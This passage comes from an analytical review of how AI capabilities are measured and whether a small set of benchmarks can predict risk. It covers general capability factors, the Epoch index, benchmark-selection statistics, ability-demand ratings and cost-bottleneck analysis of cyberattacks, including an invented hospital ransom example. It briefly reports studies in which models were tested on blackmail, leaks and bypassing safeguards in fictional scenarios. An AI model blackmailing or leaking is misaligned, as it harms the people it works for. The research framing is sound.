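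More recent studies still find a general dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then built tests of abstract reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Results on these tests correlated with results on the standard benchmarks, but the tests also measured something different. In one memory task, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when given only images and 0.989 when also given text.

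Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had complete results on his five core benchmarks, and among those the first component explained 90% of the variation. When he split the models by period and used four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 79% of the variation up to February 2023, 92% in the following year, 80% in mid-2024, and 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. In his reading, these models pulled ahead in mathematics without an equal lead in general knowledge.

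The general factor may have weakened, but the four periods contain only three, eight, seven and four models, too few to establish this. With three models, the first component explains at least half the variation whatever their scores are, and with four it explains at least a third. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models to confirm a second factor.

A much larger sample comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, asked how many independent signals those six scores contain. They used a measure called effective dimensionality:

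ED = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁ is the first component's share of the variation, p₂ the second's, and so on. One component with everything gives an ED of 1, and six equal components would give 6. For the invented models K to N, the shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5.

Across 4,576 models, the six leaderboard scores had an ED of 1.7, and the first component accounted for 75.6% of the variation. Two benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, so averaging all six counted much the same ability twice. Yet the model with the highest average ranked only 441st in mathematics. Sha and Zhao describe ED as a screening statistic rather than a count of abilities, and its value depends on which models are in the sample.

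### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the educational-testing formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope.

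Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 on the index should score 50%, because σ(0) = 0.5. It should score 73% at 160, 88% at 170, and 95% at 180. The first ten-point step on the index adds 23 percentage points to the benchmark score, but the last adds only seven.

Epoch uses all available scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

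In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham reports that one number per model closely reproduces scores on the 39 benchmarks behind the index. He also ran a principal component analysis on the newer benchmarks, filling gaps in the data with estimates from similar models. The first component explained about half the variation, and the second was barely larger than random data would produce.

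That second component rises with scores on agentic tasks and falls with scores on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". The statistical evidence for the component is weak, but it matches Anthropic's public focus on coding agents.

A more serious weakness of a general index is that it can understate the risk from specialised models. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field. A model trained only to find software flaws could score low and still be dangerous. Epoch also publishes indices for particular domains, and its cyber index uses many benchmarks that are not in the general one.

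### Why scores can move together without a common cause

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve each one separately because customers want them all. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

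Model size could also produce the pattern. If five skills all improved with size but were unrelated among models of equal size, every pair might have a correlation of 0.8 across all models. The first component would then explain 84% of the variation. Among models of equal size, it would explain only 20%, as expected for five unrelated skills.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found signs of this by comparing three statistical models on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A standard factor model leaves out language model size, and its dominant factor seemed to be largely a proxy for size. Ruan and colleagues' approach includes size but does not account for measurement error in the benchmarks. In Kearns's own model, size influences several abilities, which produce benchmark scores with some error. After adjusting for complexity, this model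 fitted the data better than the factor model, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach.

Krakauer lists further reasons for caution. Later models are better than early ones at everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests. Developers also train on overlapping internet text and optimise for well-known benchmarks. Even in people, some psychologists attribute the correlation to many small skills that different tests share, rather than to a general ability.

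Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks found a median rank correlation of 0.73, a measure that compares the order of the models rather than their exact scores. Epoch notes that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover many years of releases, because models from 2019 and 2025 will come out in the same order on almost any test.

The correlation between two benchmarks can reverse in a narrower group of models. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size. If two tests correlate at r, an average of them with positive weights cannot correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both. At −0.64 that limit is 0.42, so any combined score would poorly measure at least one of the two skills within this group.

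### Do dangerous capabilities follow the general dimension?

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined which safety benchmarks merely track general capability. The benchmarks it covered included WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues reversed WMDP's scoring so that less hazardous knowledge counted as safer. The reversed scores fell sharply as general capability rose, meaning that more capable models knew more that could help an attacker.

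However, knowledge is the dangerous capability most likely to track general capability, because multiple-choice questions about pathogens resemble the academic questions in many general benchmarks. The result therefore doesn't show whether more practical abilities, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, follow the same trend.

More recently, in *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 commercial models 1,938 questions on biology and 1,835 on chemistry. They estimated each model's ability in each subject separately, using a formula that allows for lucky guesses. The models' rankings on these published estimates have a correlation of 0.70 between the two subjects. GPT-5.5 came first in both and GPT-3.5 Turbo last in both, as we would expect if there were a general dimension of capability.

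The models between those extremes ranked quite differently in chemistry and biology. Claude Opus 4.8 was second in chemistry but ninth in biology. It answered 78.6% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 78.4% of the biology questions, compared with 84.7% for Opus 4.5. These differences are much larger than the estimates' standard errors.

The Claude models' low biology scores may still be poor evidence of what the models know. Jin and colleagues counted an empty reply as a wrong answer, and in a separate part of their study both Claude models returned nothing in more than three-quarters of conversational turns, apparently because a filter outside the model blocked the replies. If a similar filter blocked some of the biology questions, the low scores would partly reflect Anthropic's safeguards rather than missing knowledge. Tests run through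 ordinary commercial access may therefore not measure a model's full capability.

Most of the 3,773 questions also covered ordinary science, and only 304 concerned specifically hazardous topics, 265 of them in chemistry. The models ranked in nearly the same order on those 304 questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. In chemistry, at least, general scientific knowledge seems to be a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. But Jin and colleagues did not compare scores in either subject with a general index such as the ECI.

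For autonomy, the evidence comes closer to a direct comparison. METR, which tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Epoch reported that, at the ECI's launch, a five-point gain in the index went with roughly a doubling of this horizon. A reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describe what appears to be a regression of METR's results on the paper's combined capability estimates. Using a single benchmark instead usually gave a worse fit, with a median R² (the share of variation in one quantity that another predicts) of 0.62. A few single benchmarks did better, but they shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

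This favours a combined index over any one benchmark as a guide to autonomy. But the time horizon and the general index have both risen steeply over the years, so they may match much less closely among models released at about the same time.

General capability predicts what a model tends to do far less well than what it can do. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and measured the models' general knowledge with two academic tests. Knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary agent tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. In a larger group of about 40 models, the last two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is stable.

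Wang and colleagues found no factor in the safety scores stronger than random data would produce, although 18 models and five variables are too few to rule one out. Their four benchmarks mostly measure propensities, so this result is not evidence that dangerous capabilities are separate from general ability. One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, mixes propensity with capability, because a model that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe. An average across capability and safety tests would therefore be hard to interpret even if all the tests were reliable.

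Their audit also shows that correlations from a small group of models can be misleading. Across seven models, two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a tradeoff, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. *FUSE* covers 12 models, so its results warrant similar caution.

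### What variance explained means for risk

The percentage of variance explained is an average over the tests, so it can be high even when the general score doesn't predict one of them at all. Suppose models' scores on nine of ten tests are exactly proportional to one another, while their scores on the tenth are unrelated to the rest. The first component explains 90% of the variation. If the tenth test measures the bottleneck for a biological attack, the general score carries no information about that threat.

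Real dangerous skills are probably not so isolated, but even a skill that correlates strongly with the general score can differ widely among models with the same score. If the correlation is 0.9, the general score explains 81% of the variance in the skill. Among models with the same general score, the skill's standard deviation is still √(1 − 0.81), or about 44%, of its standard deviation among all models. On a test where the standard deviation among all models is 20 points, that is about 9 points, which could easily separate a model that passes a safety threshold from one that doesn't.

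The choice of benchmarks also matters. The popular benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues reviewed contain almost nothing on offensive cyber skills or automated AI R&D, so a component computed from tests like these describes how models differ in other subjects. It might also predict dangerous skills, but finding out requires measuring those skills separately.

None of these percentages bears on the separate question of linearity.

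A general index is still more useful for Vaintrob's purpose than these objections may suggest. She wanted to plot risk as the best models advance over time, and such a plot relies on capabilities rising together, even though that shared trend is poor evidence for one underlying ability. If the best models' knowledge of biology, skill at hacking and general score have all risen together for years, the general score is a reasonable first guess at where the other two are heading. It is a weaker basis for choosing between two models released in the same month.

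The guess also depends on developers continuing to improve all capabilities together. A company that removes biology papers from its training data could keep its model's general score high while the model falls behind in biology. Another could spend heavily on cyber training and get a model that is better at cyber than its general score suggests. In Burnham's contingent world, decisions like these would determine which dangerous skills a model has, and a general index fitted to earlier models could fail to predict them.

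## How could the smallest sufficient set be found?

A general score can miss a skill that a developer has improved separately, so a sufficient set will probably need several capabilities. A researcher could choose the few tests that best predict scores on all the others. They could also rate tasks by the abilities each one requires and look for a short list of abilities that predicts success, or start from a harm and work back to the steps that limit it. Of these three methods, only the last takes risk into account when choosing the set.

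### Choosing the tests that best predict the rest

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, treats each model's scores as one draw from a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The benchmarks' means, spreads and correlations describe such a distribution completely. Let z be a score's distance from the average, in standard deviations. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r, the best guess for the second score is

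z₂ = r × z₁,

and a share 1 − r² of its variance remains unexplained. With r = 0.8, a model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first benchmark should be 1.2 above average on the second, and 36% of the variance remains. With several known scores, the guess is a weighted sum of them, and the weights allow for overlap between the benchmarks.

Real scores don't follow this distribution. Smola's checks rejected it for all 57 subjects of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. But the formula still gives the best linear prediction, so the method remains usable.

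There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five of the 57 subjects. Smola uses greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the benchmark with the largest gain and considers only 275 candidates. This works well when gains shrink as the set grows, a property called submodularity. If adding a benchmark also never lowers the set's value, the greedy set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size.

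The choice of set also depends on how gain is measured. The most direct measure is explained variance, the share of variation in all the benchmarks that the chosen ones predict together. A simpler measure, facility location, scores each benchmark by its correlation with the closest chosen benchmark. Both favor benchmarks that can substitute for others. Entropy instead favors variety within the set, by adding whichever benchmark the earlier choices predict worst. Mutual information measures how much information the chosen and unchosen benchmarks share.

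Choosing tests by entropy can give a poor set, as an invented suite of six tests shows. Three mathematics tests correlate at 0.8 with one another, two biology tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each mathematics test correlates at 0.3 with each biology test. The sixth test is unrelated to the other five. After a mathematics test is chosen, the entropy criterion favors the unrelated test, because 100% of its variance is unexplained, compared with 91% for a biology test. The explained-variance criterion favors a biology test, because it also helps to predict the other biology test. If each test's variance counts as 1, for a total of 6, adding a biology test explains a further 1.33, while adding the unrelated test explains a further 1.

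Mutual information has a different weakness, which is that it starts with the benchmark that the others together predict best, and that benchmark may predict the others poorly. For example, ten unrelated scores determine their average exactly, but the average explains only 10% of the variation in each score. In one of Smola's datasets, mutual information usually started with the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. The other benchmarks together explained an estimated 95% of the variance in that score, but it explained only 17% of theirs, compared with 53% for MMLU's astronomy questions.

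Smola tested each measure on models whose scores were not used to select the benchmarks. The table shows the share of the variance in the remaining benchmarks that five selected ones predicted. MMLU has 5,452 models and no missing scores. MTEB, which tests how well models represent text as numbers, has 263 models and 56 tasks, and 77% of its scores are available. The third dataset merges nine collections and has 118 models and 114 benchmarks, with 31% of the scores available.

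| How the five were chosen | MMLU | MTEB | Merged collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.920 | 0.790 | 0.593 |
| Facility location | 0.919 | 0.767 | 0.614 |
| Entropy | 0.913 | 0.746 | 0.503 |
| Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.767 | 0.465 |
| At random | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.563 |

Scores on five chosen MMLU subjects predict scores on the other 52 very well, but five random subjects do nearly as well. On the other two datasets, facility location beat a random choice, but not by a statistically significant margin. Across eleven datasets and several set sizes, it was significantly better than random in 16 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. Smola recommends facility location. In the paper's first version, he recommended mutual information because it seemed to beat entropy in small sets, but he later traced that result to rounding noise in entropy's first choice and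 withdrew the claim.

In another experiment, more relevant to risk, Smola removed one group of related benchmarks at a time, chose five from the rest, and used them to predict scores on the removed group. On MTEB and the merged collections, the chosen five did no better than five picked at random. So a set chosen from mathematics and coding tests may be no better than a random set at predicting scores on a new hacking test.

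### How far five benchmarks go for leading models

Developers publish patchier results for the strongest models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which leaves 77% of the table empty. Their system, BenchPress, fills the gaps by matrix completion:

predicted score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

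The offsets account for some models being stronger and some benchmarks being easier. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark, and their products let the formula represent a model that is unusually good at certain kinds of test. BenchPress fits all these numbers to the known scores, with a penalty for large values, and then uses them to calculate the missing scores. For percentage scores, it works on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

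Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two such products predicted hidden scores better than a single product or three or more, and concluded that the table is effectively two-dimensional. In a table this sparse, however, adding a third product could make predictions worse even if there is a real third dimension, because there is too little data to estimate it. They also found that two components explained over 90% of the variance in blocks with no missing scores. But those blocks are small, and the one with the most benchmarks has 13 of them and only six models.

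When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. They then looked for the five benchmarks that would best recover everything else:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam
- Codeforces, which rates competitive programming
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

These brought the median error down to 3.93 points, and a cheaper five achieved 4.55.

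Both figures are optimistic because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and counted the scores they already knew as predictions with zero error. In a stricter experiment, BenchPress was trained only on older models and then tested on 27 newly released ones. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again counted as zero error, which lowers the median more as their number grows. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the reported median lies between the fifth- and sixth-smallest of the 20 real errors, so most of the real errors are larger.

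Smola tested selection methods on an earlier version of the BenchPress data and found none that significantly beat a random choice. With five benchmarks, facility location explained about 5% of the variance. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a few large errors can greatly reduce the variance explained while barely changing the median error. For safety testing, though, a large error on one dangerous skill may matter more than small errors on everything else.

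Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that being able to infer a benchmark's score doesn't make the benchmark unnecessary. Running the benchmark can show where a model fails, whether the model may have seen the test data, and how it handles new kinds of data. They also found that benchmarks are easier to predict when models' scores on them differ little, so a test that every model fails is the easiest to predict.

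### A skill that no model has yet

A method that looks for variation is likely to drop a test that no model can pass, because a guess of zero is nearly always right. Yet risk may jump when a model first succeeds. In this invented example, four models take three tests, scored as percentages.

| | Biology questions | Programming | Complete cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 45 | 1 |
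| Model 3 | 70 | 75 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 90 | 85 | 0 |

The variances are 500 for biology, 425 for programming and 0.25 for the attack test. Biology alone explains 905 of the total 925.25, because its correlation with programming is 0.98. Adding programming raises this to 925, while adding the attack test instead raises it only to 905.25. Greedy selection therefore keeps biology and programming, which together explain 99.97% of the variation, and drops the attack test.

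Suppose each percentage point of success at complete attacks adds $10 million a year in expected harm, and a fifth model scores 92 and 88 on the two chosen tests and 40 on complete attacks. Attack scores had no correlation with scores on the chosen tests, so the best linear prediction of the fifth model's attack score is the earlier models' average, 0.5%. That implies an expected harm of $5 million a year, but the actual figure is $400 million. In this example, the dropped attack test would have been a sufficient set by itself, because risk is exactly linear in its score.

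Smola solves part of the problem by rescaling the scores on all three tests to a variance of 1. Greedy selection for explained variance then adds the attack test second. But the four attack scores differ by at most one percentage point, which could be chance, so they provide almost no evidence about how attack skill will change as programming improves. If all four models had scored zero, the attack scores could not be rescaled this way because they would have no variance.

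*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) covers 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills such as pointing to objects and understanding space. It values each benchmark by multiplying the relative spread of its scores by the share of its variance that the chosen benchmarks don't explain. Four benchmarks kept 78.5% of the total value of all 12. The formula excludes any benchmark on which every model scores the same, because its value is zero however distinctive the skill it tests. That makes sense for ranking models, which is the paper's purpose, but it would be a bad rule for detecting new dangers.

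One remedy, which Smola suggests, is to put mandatory benchmarks in the set before selection begins. Greedy selection can then fill the remaining places. But someone has to decide which benchmarks are mandatory, and they can't do that from past scores.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) starts from the tasks instead of the scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) predefine 18 scales in their *Nature* paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The scales include reasoning, comprehension, attention, knowledge of different sciences, and "volume", which represents how long a task would take a person. Each scale has a rubric for judging how much of that ability a task demands. The method then has three steps.

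1. Rate each task on all 18 scales. The ratings are its demand profile.
2. Give a model many rated tasks and see how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. The results form its ability profile.
3. Rate a new task, compare its demands with the model's abilities, and predict whether the model will succeed.

The profiles can also explain results that look odd when tasks are ranked on a single scale from easy to hard. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the *Nature* paper's secondary authors, gives the example of systems that can do advanced mathematics but struggle to play Pokémon. A long game may require little mathematical knowledge but a lot of some other ability.

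The ADeLe Team measured the accuracy of its predictions for 15 models using AUROC. This is the probability that the predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen task that the model solved than to one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the predictor had been trained on other examples of the same tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. On unseen tasks, it ranged from 0.73 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.85 for GPT-4o, with an average of 0.80.

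The average AUROC fell by only about 0.03 between seen and unseen tasks, which is encouraging for predicting success at tasks too dangerous to run. But a good AUROC shows only that the predictions rank tasks in roughly the right order, not that a predicted 10% chance is really 10%.

ADeLe also partly avoids the problem of skills that no model has. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that most models in a generation lack, because that ability doesn't explain any of the differences between them. A demand rating comes from the task itself, so the ability appears in the task's profile even if every model fails.

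The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were said to measure with those they actually measured. SciBench had the highest validity score, at 40%, and nine of the 14 scored 0%. A list of benchmark names can therefore misrepresent a capability set.

The same ratings could turn a threat model into a list of required abilities. This is a proposal, and the numbers are invented. For the earlier example of a ransom attack on a hospital, an expert might rate each step on three of the scales.

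| Step | Technical knowledge | Reasoning | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in the software | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Turn it into a working attack | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Lock the records | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Collect the ransom | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Required for the whole attack** | **4** | **5** | **4** |

The last row lists the highest demand in each column. A model with abilities of 5, 4 and 4 falls short only in the reasoning needed to turn the flaw into a working attack. If a person would do that step, the researcher removes it from the table, and the requirement for reasoning drops to 4. Repeating this for every threat would show which abilities models still fall short in, and those abilities would form the set.

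To make the set smaller, a researcher could remove scales one at a time, restoring any whose removal makes predictions worse. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of scales mattered little as long as researchers then tested which ones had predictive power for a given model and collection of tasks, which suggests that this approach could work.

The method may not carry over to attacks, however. A model with an independent 80% chance of completing each of the four steps would complete all four only 41% of the time. The published results also come mostly from exams and similar tests, on models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and some points on the ability curves depend on a single task. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version in early 2025.

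### Working back from harm

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) divide an attack into stages, treat a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's resources, and ask how AI would change the resources that step requires. The Frontier Model Forum's bottleneck assessments depend on experts' views of what attackers lack, whereas a step's share of resources is a number that others can check.

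The invented costs below show how the rule works. AI first cuts the cost of finding flaws by 90%, then does the same for building attacks. Bold figures mark the bottlenecks.

| Stage | Without AI | Cheaper flaw-finding | Cheaper attack-building too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the target | $5,000 | $5,000 | **$5,000** |
| Find a flaw | **$45,000** | $4,500 | **$4,500** |
| Build the attack | **$30,000** | **$30,000** | $3,000 |
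| Gain access | **$15,000** | **$15,000** | **$15,000** |
| Avoid detection | $5,000 | $5,000 | **$5,000** |
| Total | $100,000 | $59,500 | $32,500 |

There are three bottlenecks at first, two once finding flaws gets cheaper, and four once building attacks gets cheaper too. Two of those four are stages that were originally too cheap to count. A set of bottleneck skills can therefore go out of date because of the progress it is meant to track, and researchers would have to recalculate it as models improve. The attacker's cost is also only one part of risk. Estimating the expected harm from cheaper attacks takes a full risk model, which also has to estimate how many more attacks people would attempt.

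*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of analysis "risk-first" and argues for a capabilities-first analysis instead. The analyst lists 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities and considers which risks each combination might enable. The post argues that people who start from a familiar threat tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe about it. It describes itself as 30 to 60 minutes of work and includes no trial of the method.

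The search is difficult because 18 capabilities form 262,143 combinations, and 50 form more than a quadrillion. The post says the analysis may prove intractable and suggests starting with the most important risks and capabilities. One shortcut is to look only for the smallest combinations that enable a risk, since adding capabilities to them won't remove it. Only 987 combinations contain three or fewer of the 18 capabilities.

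The list has to include knowledge, which the post also sets aside on the grounds that information does nothing without the ability to act on it. A person can supply that ability. If a capable chemist lacks one piece of information, a model that provides it increases the risk even if the model can do nothing else.

Capabilities-first analysis could uncover threats that nobody has listed, while risk-first analysis shows which skills matter for known threats. Both produce a list of threats and the skills each one requires, and the researcher still has to find the smallest set. Suppose one threat requires finding flaws and building attacks, another requires laboratory planning and persuasion, and a third requires finding flaws and persuasion. Every threat requires finding flaws or persuasion, so the set needs only those two skills. As long as models fail at both, and people can't supply the missing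 skills, none of the three threats can succeed.

That two-skill set is enough to rule out danger but not to estimate it. Once a model becomes persuasive, the second threat depends on laboratory planning, which the set omits. To be sufficient in Vaintrob's sense, a set must predict risk both before and after models start passing the tests, which requires the larger set.

### Testing whether a set is sufficient

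However a researcher arrives at a set, its sufficiency is a claim that data could contradict. The following test is a proposal.

1. Fix the set in advance, and decide how small an improvement in prediction is too small to matter.
2. Obtain a risk estimate for each of many AI models, either from a quantitative risk model or from experts who have seen all the test results. A risk model that uses only scores from the set as inputs won't do, because the set would pass automatically.
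3. Predict these estimates from average ability and coverage, then from the individual scores in the set, and finally from those scores plus each omitted score. Allow for curves, since sufficiency doesn't require a straight line.
4. Compare the errors on AI models that played no part in fitting the predictions, preferably entire model families or later releases.

Suppose the typical error is $30 million with average ability and coverage, $12 million with the individual scores, and $11.5 million with the most useful omitted score added. The added score reduces the error by about 4%, so if the researcher decided to ignore improvements below 5%, the set includes enough capabilities. But reducing the individual scores to an average and a coverage figure loses a lot of information. If adding an omitted score had cut the error to $4 million, the set would be too small.

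With 40 omitted scores and a 5% false-positive rate for each, about two would appear to help by chance, so any apparent improvement needs checking on a fresh group of models. A set could also pass the test while missing a necessary skill, because a skill that no model in the sample has can't improve the predictions, as in the attack example.

To deal with this, the researcher could ask experts to rate invented models as well as real ones. Two models might have identical scores on everything in the set, while one could guide a novice through laboratory work far better than any existing model. If the experts rate that model as much riskier, the set is not sufficient for future models, even if it was sufficient for all the current ones. The ratings would still reflect only what the experts believe, so a danger that none of them had thought of would not affect the result.

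## On what scale could risk be linear in capability?

Linearity, unlike sufficiency, needs a scale with meaningful units. The claim that equal steps in capability add equal amounts of risk makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of capability, and probably no common measure of AI has this property.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Someone who can tell only which of two baths is hotter has an ordinal scale of temperature. They could label three baths 1, 2, 3 or 1, 10, 50 equally well, because only the order of the labels carries information.

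Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which the sizes of the gaps are meaningful too. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). But the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, those two temperatures are 293.15 and 283.15, so the first is only 3.5% higher than the second.

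| Scale | Changes that lose no information | What it lets us say about models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | X is more capable than Y |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The step from X to Y is twice the step from Y to Z |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | X is twice as capable as Y |

The claim that risk is linear in capability, R = r + kA, requires capability to be measured on an interval scale. Rescaling A to A′ = mA + c, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes the line's slope and intercept but keeps it straight. The stronger claim that doubling capability doubles risk requires a ratio scale and zero risk at zero capability. Vaintrob's "true" milestones form only an ordinal scale as long as nobody knows how far apart they are.

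### Why the claim is empty without a unit

Suppose risk is R = f(A), where A is a capability score and f is any curve that always rises. Define a new score, B = f(A). B ranks models in the same order as A because f always rises, but risk is linear in B because R = B.

Changing the capability scale can straighten any rising risk curve or bend any straight one. The earlier example of a curved relationship, R = 100 × A³, becomes R = 100 × B on a new scale where B = A³. Models at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the old scale are at 0.008, 0.064, 0.216 and 0.512 on the new one, and every 0.1 on the new scale adds 10 units of risk. So linearity is a claim about the world only if something other than the risk curve determines the capability scale.

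Rescaling scores can also change which model has the higher average. Suppose Model P scores 0.5 on each of two skills, while Model Q scores 0.2 on one and 0.7 on the other. P's average is higher, at 0.5 to Q's 0.45. Squaring every score preserves the order of models on each skill, but the averages become 0.25 for P and 0.265 for Q, which puts Q ahead. So without a unit for each skill, average ability can't even rank models reliably. Coverage avoids this problem because a model that passes a bar of 0.8 on the old scale also passes the matching bar of 0.64 on the new one.

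### The argument that no good scale exists

Gregory Lewis makes the fullest case against the existing measures in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which he posted on the EA Forum on 4 August 2026. He wrote it as a contractor for Forethought, Vaintrob's organisation, and thanks her for comments.

Lewis splits measurement into two steps, from the number to the thing the test measured, and from that thing to what we care about. In sprinting, both steps are close to exact, since a runner who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. In football, we can measure running speed precisely, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Even when both steps are inexact, the higher scorer is probably still the better one, but we can infer how much better only if both steps are close to exact.

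Risk isn't linear in **raw scores**, because the same ten-point gain can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the task. An autopilot that gives the right control input 99% of the time may be as useless as one that manages 90%, since the gains that make it usable come in the last fraction of a percent. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and raising it further matters less.

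**Elo ratings**, which come from chess, are a better scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, whether the players are beginners or masters. Each rating corresponds to a Bradley–Terry strength, and doubling that strength doubles a player's odds of winning against any opponent. Strength is therefore a ratio scale, but it measures the odds of winning rather than how good the player is. If one model beats another at competitive programming 99.9% of the time, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but we wouldn't call it a thousand times better at programming. Cyber-offence may be a partial exception, since an attack on a defended network is a contest and the attacker's odds of winning are close to what the defender cares about.

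**Prediction loss** measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which has real units and correlates weakly with intelligence, though halving it doesn't double intelligence. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, the measure OpenAI is considering for its thresholds, which is e raised to the power of the loss. When loss falls in equal steps from 2.0 to 1.5 to 1.0, perplexity falls in unequal steps from 7.4 to 4.5 to 2.7. Either measure works for a rule that safeguards must be in place before a model crosses a given level, because such a rule uses only the order of the values.

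### How a formula sets the intervals in an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index looks more like an interval scale, because it expresses each benchmark score as a function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This function is called the link function, and Epoch uses the S-shaped logistic curve. Lewis objects that the link function determines which steps are equal. In the earlier example, three equal steps on the index raised a benchmark score by 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. With a straight-line link, the first step would be about three times as large a gain in capability as the last.

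According to Lewis, Epoch's paper found that the logistic curve and a straight line clipped at 0% and 100% fitted the data almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). He considers this a minor problem in itself, because any reasonable link function gives much the same broad trend.

He is more worried by the assumption that the link between general capability and score has the same shape for every benchmark. It is hard to see why this should be true of chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks alike. People also build benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks covered narrower ranges of ability, scores could climb steadily while real progress slowed. The index can correct for this only by assuming the common shape.

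Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. He suggests that this shift towards tests of reasoning, for models trained to reason, may explain part of the index's apparent acceleration in 2024. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, because benchmarks could have become steeper even if the index still measured capability correctly.

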